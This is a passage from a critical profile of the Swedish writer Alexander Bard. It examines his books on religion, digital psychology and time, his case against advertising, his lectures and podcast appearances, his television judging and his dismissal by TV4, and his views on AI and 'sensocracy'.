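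Burning Man also explains the book's interest in "participatory culture", in which the people who attend an event also create it. If God is something a community makes together, taking part is a form of worship. The current e-book of Bard and Söderqvist's *Syntheism* (2025) lists chapters on participatory culture, rituals and psychedelic practices, and on temples and monasteries. Bard told the South China Morning Post that the internet was the Holy Spirit because it connected seven billion people in real time, although fewer than half of them were online in 2014.

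### *Digital Libido*: adults who stay children

*Digital Libido: Sex, Power and Violence in the Network Society* came out in autumn 2018, according to ModernCTO's *Episode 476*. In the book, Bard and Söderqvist use Freud and Nietzsche to argue that digital culture keeps adults childish. Bard described a similar psychology in August 2024, in three conversations about the next book with Jim Rutt, an American podcaster and former technology executive.

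In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 253*, Bard starts from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who built on Freud. An infant longs for the breast, and adults keep looking for some small object that will make the world feel whole again. Bard calls this object the "mamilla". It may be a drink, a drug, or a diamond that seems to repair a marriage. The alternative is the "phallus", his symbol for the adult world and future goals. People who never turn towards it become what Nietzsche called the last man, who wants only comfort and entertainment and assumes the present order is inevitable.

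Bard's digital example is TikTok, which he accuses of using psychologists to capture people's attention. The theory implies that an endless feed gives users small comforts that leave them little reason to want anything bigger. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 252 Alexander Bard Part 2* (2024) also covered libido and its opposite, "mortido", the pull towards death.

The theory is hard to test. Bard told Rutt that more twenty-year-olds than ever were arriving at psychiatric emergency units, and blamed nihilism. He gave no figures, and such a rise could also mean that young people had become more willing to ask for help or that ordinary clinics were full. He also doesn't offer a clear way to tell a childish wish from an adult one. He counts a diamond as a comfort and a skyscraper as a goal, but people could want to buy one and build the other for the same reason.

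The psychology also conflicts with *Syntheism*, in which Bard and Söderqvist treated dissolving the self in the community as a high point of religious life. In the same book, they described the infant's longing for its mother as a wish to dissolve the lonely self. By their theory, then, a worshipper lost in a festival crowd wants much the same thing as the infant.

### *Process and Event*: the circle and the line

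*Process and Event* has 560 pages of text and a 40-page glossary. According to the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 250*, Rutt gave up a third of the way through on his first attempt and spent 25 hours on the second. He pressed Bard on several points but was a sympathetic host. Rutt belongs to Game B, a movement to design a successor to present-day society, and Bard recommended Game B to listeners as a natural partner to the book. The conversations are therefore closer to an author's explanation than to an independent review.

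The book contrasts two ways of understanding time. Nomadology treats time as a circle, as nomads might when they see the seasons return and each generation repeat the life of the one before. Eventology treats it as a line, on which a single event can change everything that comes after. Bard's main example is the Israelites' departure from Egypt. He argues that people need both views. A farmer who sows every spring follows the circle. One who turns a wilderness into a garden creates an event, and must then tend the garden every year.

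Bard dates the split between the two views to more than 4,000 years ago, when the ancestors of the Indians and the Iranians separated on either side of the Hindu Kush. India kept the circular view, while in Iran Zoroaster proposed that people could change the world. Christianity and Islam later adopted this linear view. Bard thinks both sides then went wrong. The East grew so attached to repetition that it became poor and Europe conquered it. Christians and Muslims decided that the great event had already happened, and they have been re-enacting it ever since.

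This history is too neat, and some of Bard's other remarks count against it. He told Rutt that slavery had made the European colonial powers enormously rich, which explains much of their advantage without any theory of time. He also admires the workers at a Toyota factory in Japan for constantly improving their product, which does not fit the idea of a culture stuck in repetition. And he associates repetition with the feminine and novelty with the masculine, but supports this with myth rather than evidence.

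The first chapter adds two more kinds of time, the space-time of physics and "hyper-time", a time without space that might have existed before the Big Bang. Rutt could not see what hyper-time contributed to an argument about human societies. Bard replied that philosophy is an art form and has to be interesting rather than right. In *Syntheism* he had claimed that physics supported him and treated indeterminism as proved. By 2024 he considered determinism versus indeterminism a false choice and called the universe "trans-deterministic". The new position is easier to defend, but it gives readers less reason to believe the metaphysics.

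Bard is more concrete about the groups people should live in. He calls the basic human group the "socion" and gives it two sizes, a clan of about 150 people and a tribe of up to 1,500. In groups of fewer than 1,500, he says, loyalty makes police unnecessary. His example is Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with a few hundred inhabitants, a police officer and, according to him, no crime. But he also mentions that the teenagers leave for Cape Town, which would reduce crime on an island of any size.

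### The barred absolute

Rutt counted 209 uses of "barred absolute" in the book and was still unsure what it meant. The term adapts Lacan's "barred subject", the idea that people cannot fully see themselves, the way singers cannot hear their own voices as others do. A barred absolute is something in the world that a person cannot know. Bard's clearest example is the world after that person's death.

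He also applies the term to limits that a culture sets, such as keeping pornography from children or requiring school mathematics before university mathematics. Rutt objected that these are not absolute, since children grow up and students can learn the mathematics. Bard answered that the term is lowercase in the book when it refers to limits that people can overcome, and capitalized only when it refers to the one limit that nobody can.

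Bard wants the capitalised version to defeat nihilism. He imagines a "Tower of God" with a sign on the door telling visitors that they cannot enter but their children may. People who accept the sign can stop worrying about how history ends and decide what to do with the years they have. Rutt, then 70, found this convincing because he expects Game B to take about 60 years. But he already had a project he cared about. Someone who cares about nothing can agree that the future is unknowable and still not care about it, so the argument is more useful for helping people live with a purpose than for giving them one.

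In two further images, the "Garden of God" stands for a planet that people tend as a set of parks, and the "City of God" for a world in which strangers no longer kill one another. Bard expects small improvements to lead there. He calls this "protopian", a word borrowed from Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. He now wants to get rid of utopias, although *Syntheism* had declared that a society without a utopia is dead. He also imagines a "Messiah Machine", a technology that might prevent nuclear war, solve climate change or carry life into space in place of human beings. He makes the saviour a machine to avoid a human tyrant, but people would still have to control a machine with that much power.

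In the 2024 conversations, Bard said he would turn next to teleology, the study of purposes and goals. By then, he and Söderqvist had moved the rights to all six books to Aniara, a publishing start-up in which both are involved, so Aniara's praise of the books is not independent.

### The case against advertising

The most practical proposal in the 2024 conversations is to abolish advertising. Bard starts from attentionalism, arguing that advertisers take people's attention and, with it, their time. He lists three ways to pay for a service: the user pays, the government pays, or an advertiser pays and gets access to the user's mind. He thinks future generations may well regard the end of advertising as a greater achievement than the end of slavery.

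Rutt would ban advertising on the internet. He argued that websites had to be worth paying for until about 2004, when computing became cheap enough for advertisers to cover the whole cost. Bard, who calls himself a libertarian Marxist, rejects a ban. He wants people to leave advertising as the Israelites left Egypt, by paying for ad-free services and persuading their friends to do the same.

The comparison with slavery weakens Bard's argument. He says slavery ended because people grew tired of it and factory owners found free workers more productive. But enslaved people could not simply leave, and it took rebellions, laws and a civil war to free them. If advertising resembles slavery, Rutt's ban is the more natural conclusion. Bard also accepts that those who stay behind will form the consumtariat, so his plan would free an elite from advertising and leave it in place for everyone else.

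Rutt's alternative is a "personal information agent", software that would filter the internet for its owner. He estimated that Facebook earned about two dollars a month from each user and Twitter only 25 cents. An agent could offer Twitter a dollar instead, collect the data and show its owner perhaps 20 items a day. At first it would be a luxury costing about 100 dollars a month. Rutt would also look at advertisements if he were paid ten dollars for each, which Bard compared to volunteering to be the last slave. The figures probably make the deal look too easy, because people who can afford such an agent are worth more to advertisers than the average user.

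Bard said that he and Söderqvist had already described these agents in *The Netocrats*, calling them curators. That stretches the original idea, since those curators rule over networks, while Rutt's agent takes orders from its owner. Bard and Rutt also praised the AI search company Perplexity for having no advertisements, and Bard saw this as evidence that attentionalism would work. Three months later, in November 2024, Perplexity began testing advertisements in the United States.

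## Lectures, television and podcasts

Bard also explains his ideas in lectures and podcasts, to people who may never read his books. On television, he instead judged singers and variety acts for the Swedish channel TV4, which dropped him in June 2020 after his posts about Black Lives Matter.

### The lecture circuit

Bard's speaker agency, Speakersnet, markets him mainly to businesses. Its Swedish sales sheet from December 2022 is aimed at clients who have heard that universities will shrink, that educational technology will take over and that India and China will lead a new global market, but cannot yet see how it all fits together. A later Speakersnet page adds the role of AI in leadership and management. The agency is selling a single story that connects these changes. Bard also lectures in executive education at the Stockholm School of Economics, where he once studied.

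The organisers of a 2011 technology conference in Amsterdam chose Bard as their "wildcard", a speaker who is provocative, weird and perhaps slightly uncontrollable. They usually look for speakers who are inspiring, well known and funny, but they also try to invite one wildcard, according to The Next Web's *Announcing Alexander Bard; the most exciting wildcard of TNW2011* (2011). They put him on a panel with Andrew Keen, a critic of internet culture, and Rick Falkvinge, founder of the Swedish Pirate Party. Bard cheerfully described all three as "motormouths".

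In Amsterdam, Bard gave the organisers the kind of answers they wanted. Asked about the future of the web, he replied that the internet was now the world, and that the only question was what the tiny part still offline would look like. About two thirds of the world's people were offline at the time. He also said that Western governments frightened him more than those of the Middle East, because they would have stopped that year's uprising in Cairo earlier and more malignly than Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, ever could. Mubarak's government had cut off almost the whole country's internet that January, which weakens the comparison.

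The organisers were also careless with the facts. They announced that "Crucified" had spent eight weeks at number one on the Eurochart, but it never reached number one there.

The NEXT conference in Berlin and Øredev, a Swedish conference for software developers, introduced Bard in almost the same words. Both mentioned his haute couture shorts, his large beard and his habit of scribbling on whiteboards instead of showing slides. A whiteboard suits a speaker who talks fast and likes to change direction, since he can add to a timeline as he goes, but it leaves the audience with no slides with sources to check afterwards.

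Both conferences also said that his lectures had consistently topped the ratings at major business events, but neither named an event or gave a score. The shared wording suggests that the two organisers reused the same promotional text, so it does not count as two endorsements. Speakersnet also prints thanks from clients, including the head of a trade association for fibre broadband, who called Bard's contribution an important element in the success of a conference with more than 3,000 participants. This is evidence of a satisfied client, but the agency chooses which letters to print.

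The agency claims that Bard predicted the AI revolution more than three decades ago. That would put the prediction in the early 1990s at the latest, when he was in Army of Lovers and had not yet given a public lecture. The agency does not cite a text or recording from those years.

### The argument on stage

By 2013 Bard had given three TEDx talks, at local events licensed to use the TED name. INK, an Indian conference, recorded Bard's talk *The End of Capitalism* at its 2019 meeting in Jaisalmer. The title repeats the best-known claim of the Futurica Trilogy, that attention is replacing money as the source of power. INK's page for the talk shows only 614 views, though people may have watched it elsewhere.

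Bard had presented the history behind that claim at NEXT Berlin in 2012. According to 33rd Square's *Alexander Bard On The Internet Revolution* (2012), he told the audience that predicting the future of the information society requires a new account of the past as a series of information revolutions, of which the internet is the fourth. 33rd Square found the talk enlightening, although some of its conclusions seemed obvious. In a 2025 interview with the writer Max Borders, Bard gave the sequence as spoken language, written text, the printing press and the internet (Borders, *Philosophy. Technology. Liberation*, 2025).

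A sequence of four stages is easy to remember and to draw on a whiteboard. It also flatters audiences at technology conferences, who hear that they are living through one of the few real turning points in history and are on the winning side.

Bard makes the same point with a story about the French Revolution, told on ModernCTO, a podcast for people who run technology departments. In his telling, the Parisians of 1789 were shabby and lived in small apartments, but they could read, write and count, and they had newspapers and encyclopedias. The 40,000 nobles at Versailles could not read, write or count, so they relied on rumours and etiquette until the Parisians got rid of them. Bard compares today's politicians, old industries and universities to those nobles.

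The story is memorable but wrong about the nobles. They could read, so a difference in literacy cannot explain why they lost. Bard could fix the argument by saying that print helped their opponents to organise, which is closer to what he and Söderqvist wrote in *The Netocrats*. That would make a weaker story, though, because the old elite would look less helpless.

Bard's advice to companies is more modest and more convincing, and a manager can use it without accepting any theory of history. When a client wants to send out a newsletter, he asks the staff what they would do if another company had sent it to them. They go pale, he says, and admit they would treat it as spam. He tells them they may have to improve the product before they have anything worth communicating.

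Bard speaks to spiritual audiences as well as commercial ones. He told Joel Beasley, the host of ModernCTO, that he had addressed a world conference of Burning Man organisers, and that everybody cried when he said that what they did in the desert was deeply spiritual. Bard is the only source for that reaction. He tells both the organisers and technologists that they are already building what comes next.

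### The harsh judge

Bard was a judge on the Swedish version of *Idol*, a contest for solo singers, from August 2011 until 2015. One of his fellow judges was Anders Bagge, who has produced records for Celine Dion. Bard had relevant experience, having built Alcazar and BWO around little-known singers. People soon compared him to Simon Cowell, the famously rude British judge, because he was so blunt, and the South China Morning Post described his role as "the nasty judge".

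TV4 was open about Bard's nastiness. In September 2013 the programme's YouTube account posted a clip whose title was a quote of him swearing at a contestant. A harsh judge helps a talent show because viewers can side with the contestant, and because his praise seems to mean more. The format also favours short remarks, which fit easily into a clip.

In March 2017 Bard moved to *Talang*, the Swedish *Got Talent*, where he was one of four judges for four seasons. The comedian David Batra and the singer LaGaylia Frazier were on the panel throughout. *Talang* accepts almost any kind of act, and one group of contestants in 2018 included a drag performer, a magician, a dog act, a balancing act and an impressionist. Bard's knowledge of pop production was of little use in judging most of these, but he could always offer a strong reaction, and each judge had a buzzer for rejecting an act without explanation.

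Bard's last *Talang* final took place on 13 March 2020. In the following months, Black Lives Matter protests spread around the world after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man. Bard attacked the movement in a series of Twitter posts. On 13 June, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported heavy criticism of the posts, which many people considered racist, and the public broadcaster Sveriges Radio reported that TV4 was ending its work with him.

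TV4 dismissed Bard between seasons of *Talang*. When the show returned in January 2021, Edward af Sillén and Sarah Dawn Finer had replaced him and Frazier, who had also left.

TV4 had used Bard's rudeness for nearly a decade in contests where the participants had asked for a verdict and the producers decided what to broadcast. On Twitter, he published his remarks himself, about people who were not contestants. Speakersnet still advertised him in its 2022 sales sheet as the tough judge from both programmes, without mentioning how the second job had ended.

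The posts also ended Bard's second period in the Liberals, a Swedish party. The party announced his departure after a conversation with him, but he wrote on Twitter that he had left the party, not the other way round. He then returned to the Citizens' Coalition, a small party he had quit in December 2019. On 14 March 2026 the news service Omni reported that he was joining the Liberals for a third time, after they dropped their refusal to let the nationalist Sweden Democrats into government. The same change made the former Liberal political secretary Rasmus S Andersson leave the party, according to Gasslander (2026), in *Avhoppade liberalen till C*.

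### An hour without interruptions

Bard was a regular podcast guest well before he lost the television job. In August 2018, between two seasons of *Talang*, he appeared on Future Skills, a podcast by Ludvig Sunström and Mikael Syding. Faarkrog's (2018) summary in *E23* covers only the first of three parts, including Bard's remarks on AI, nuclear war, sex robots and the faults of patriarchy and matriarchy. In this account, patriarchy leads to tyranny and corruption, while under matriarchy everyone sits in circles and nothing gets done. Faarkrog reports no argument for these claims.

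Beasley invited Bard in 2022 because he needed a guest who would talk about censorship by technology companies. Executives at large companies did not want to discuss it, and other guests had turned every question into party politics, in some interviews so much that he could not air them. Bard also talked about politics. Within twenty minutes he had called an academic career a path "for losers" and accused universities of pushing companies to hire for diversity of looks rather than of opinions and talents. Beasley did not challenge this. He admired how fluently Bard spoke, and said he felt as if he were crossing a minefield whenever he raised such subjects himself.

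During the 49 minutes, Bard also gave a detailed answer about censorship. He compared an online forum to a dinner party where the host may throw out a guest who ruins it for everyone else, and called this the good kind of censorship. He objected to control that users cannot see, and wanted platforms such as Twitter to publish every day which posts they had removed and whom they had banned. He said moderators should be experienced and very well paid, and that the best candidate is the toughest person who loves the group. He complained that Facebook had given the work to teenagers in Ireland, who policed countries whose languages they did not speak.

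The comparison works for a forum of a few hundred people who can easily find another party. Bard accepted that it does not work for Twitter or Facebook, which he described as open squares for the underclass. He expects serious discussion to move to smaller, closed networks. This follows from his theory of the netocracy, but it leaves Beasley's question about the big platforms mostly unanswered, because millions of people will still use them.

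A long interview gives a guest room to explain himself, but how closely he is questioned depends on the host. Bard told Beasley that he and Söderqvist had predicted the war between Russia and Ukraine. In the next sentence he said they had predicted a war between "paradigms", a much vaguer forecast that could fit many conflicts. Beasley was already thinking about a return visit. Jim Rutt questioned Bard more closely in their 2024 conversations about *Process and Event*. Their first conversation was The Jim Rutt Show's *EP95 Alexander Bard on God in the Internet Age* (2020).

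Beasley runs no advertisements during his episodes. Instead, companies can pay to appear as guests. Bard, who wants to abolish advertising, praised the arrangement and told him to write a book about it. Listeners avoid interruptions, but a paid guest's whole interview may serve as an advertisement. Beasley said his team found Bard while looking for someone to discuss censorship, so nothing suggests that Bard paid.

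The AI researcher Balazs Kegl recorded four conversations with Bard, most of them well over an hour long. Kegl described the first, published in November 2024, as "brotherly love at first sight". The others covered tantric sex, the American election, AI and, in June 2025, Bard's plans for a book on mysticism. Kegl's episode notes for *I, scientist with Balazs Kegl* show that he then brought Bard's ideas into his interviews with Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University. He discussed ageing and death with Levin using terms from *Process and Event*, and borrowed Bard's word "pathic" for the physical side of reality.

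Borders, who interviewed Bard in November 2025, was another sympathetic host, since both men favour decentralisation and individual liberty. Bard introduced him to "chronomics", the idea of organising life around time instead of money once markets have solved the economic questions. This is a natural extension of attentionalism, but markets would first have to solve those questions for everyone, because people who worry about the rent cannot treat time as their main concern.

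Bard explained his preference for these formats to Beasley by saying that newspapers had never printed the truth about him, and that it came out only with the internet. In the same interview he recalled that when he was six, his father gave him five newspapers a day, ranging from communist to Pentecostal, so that he would learn to see every side. Seeing every side of Bard's own ideas would include listening to some hosts who disagree with him.

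### Bard on AI

In his 2012 keynote at Øredev, Bard proposed that "something sentient" was emerging from all the code and information people put into their machines, and that the internet controlled people more than they controlled it. By 2018, according to Faarkrog, he was making the narrower claim that machines can combine their knowledge in a way people cannot, so if one robot knows something, all robots will know it. This is roughly true of robots that run the same software, because one update can reach them all, but competing companies usually have good reasons not to share what their machines have learned.

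On ModernCTO he described how AI could replace politicians. Cameras, microphones and other sensors already record much of what people do, and he thinks an AI could use this data to work out what they want far better than a politician could by guessing. He questioned the need to vote every four years when people vote every second through their behaviour. He calls this system "sensocracy" and considers it unavoidable. He wants to prevent the Chinese version, which has a single ruler at the top, by dividing power between competing bodies, as the American constitution does.

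The proposal is hard to reconcile with other things Bard has said. If TikTok keeps people childish, as he believes, their behaviour online can't be a reliable guide to what they want from a government. Kegl's notes for March 2025 summarise a discussion in which democracy is about the king not getting killed when he loses power, not about the will of the people. If that is right, an AI that knew the will of the people perfectly would still not replace an election, because people would have no way to remove whoever ran it.

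Bard is more hopeful about recommendation algorithms. He wants them to reflect the user without interference from advertisers or politicians, but also to include things the user will probably dislike. His example is a Spotify playlist on which every tenth song is random. He said people love the idea because it keeps a playlist from being boring, but gave no figures. He also guaranteed Beasley that AI would find talented people wherever they live and create a meritocracy, while leaving enormous differences in power between the top and the bottom.

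According to Acast's *Alexander Bard part 3*, the argument in the March 2025 conversation was that AI cannot do abduction (inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence) and lacks the emotional intelligence needed for creativity. Kegl was inclined to agree, having argued elsewhere that language models would not lead to a runaway superintelligence. The claim that creativity needs emotional intelligence was already doubtful. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which has no emotions, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move so unexpected that Lee called the program creative.

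By November 2025 Bard was describing AI as a layer of the internet, which keeps his four-stage history intact. He warned Borders against adopting AI naively at work and in private life. Borders lists AI as a separate stage after the internet. If Borders is right, by Bard's own reasoning AI should produce a new ruling class, and the netocrats would be the next elite to lose power.
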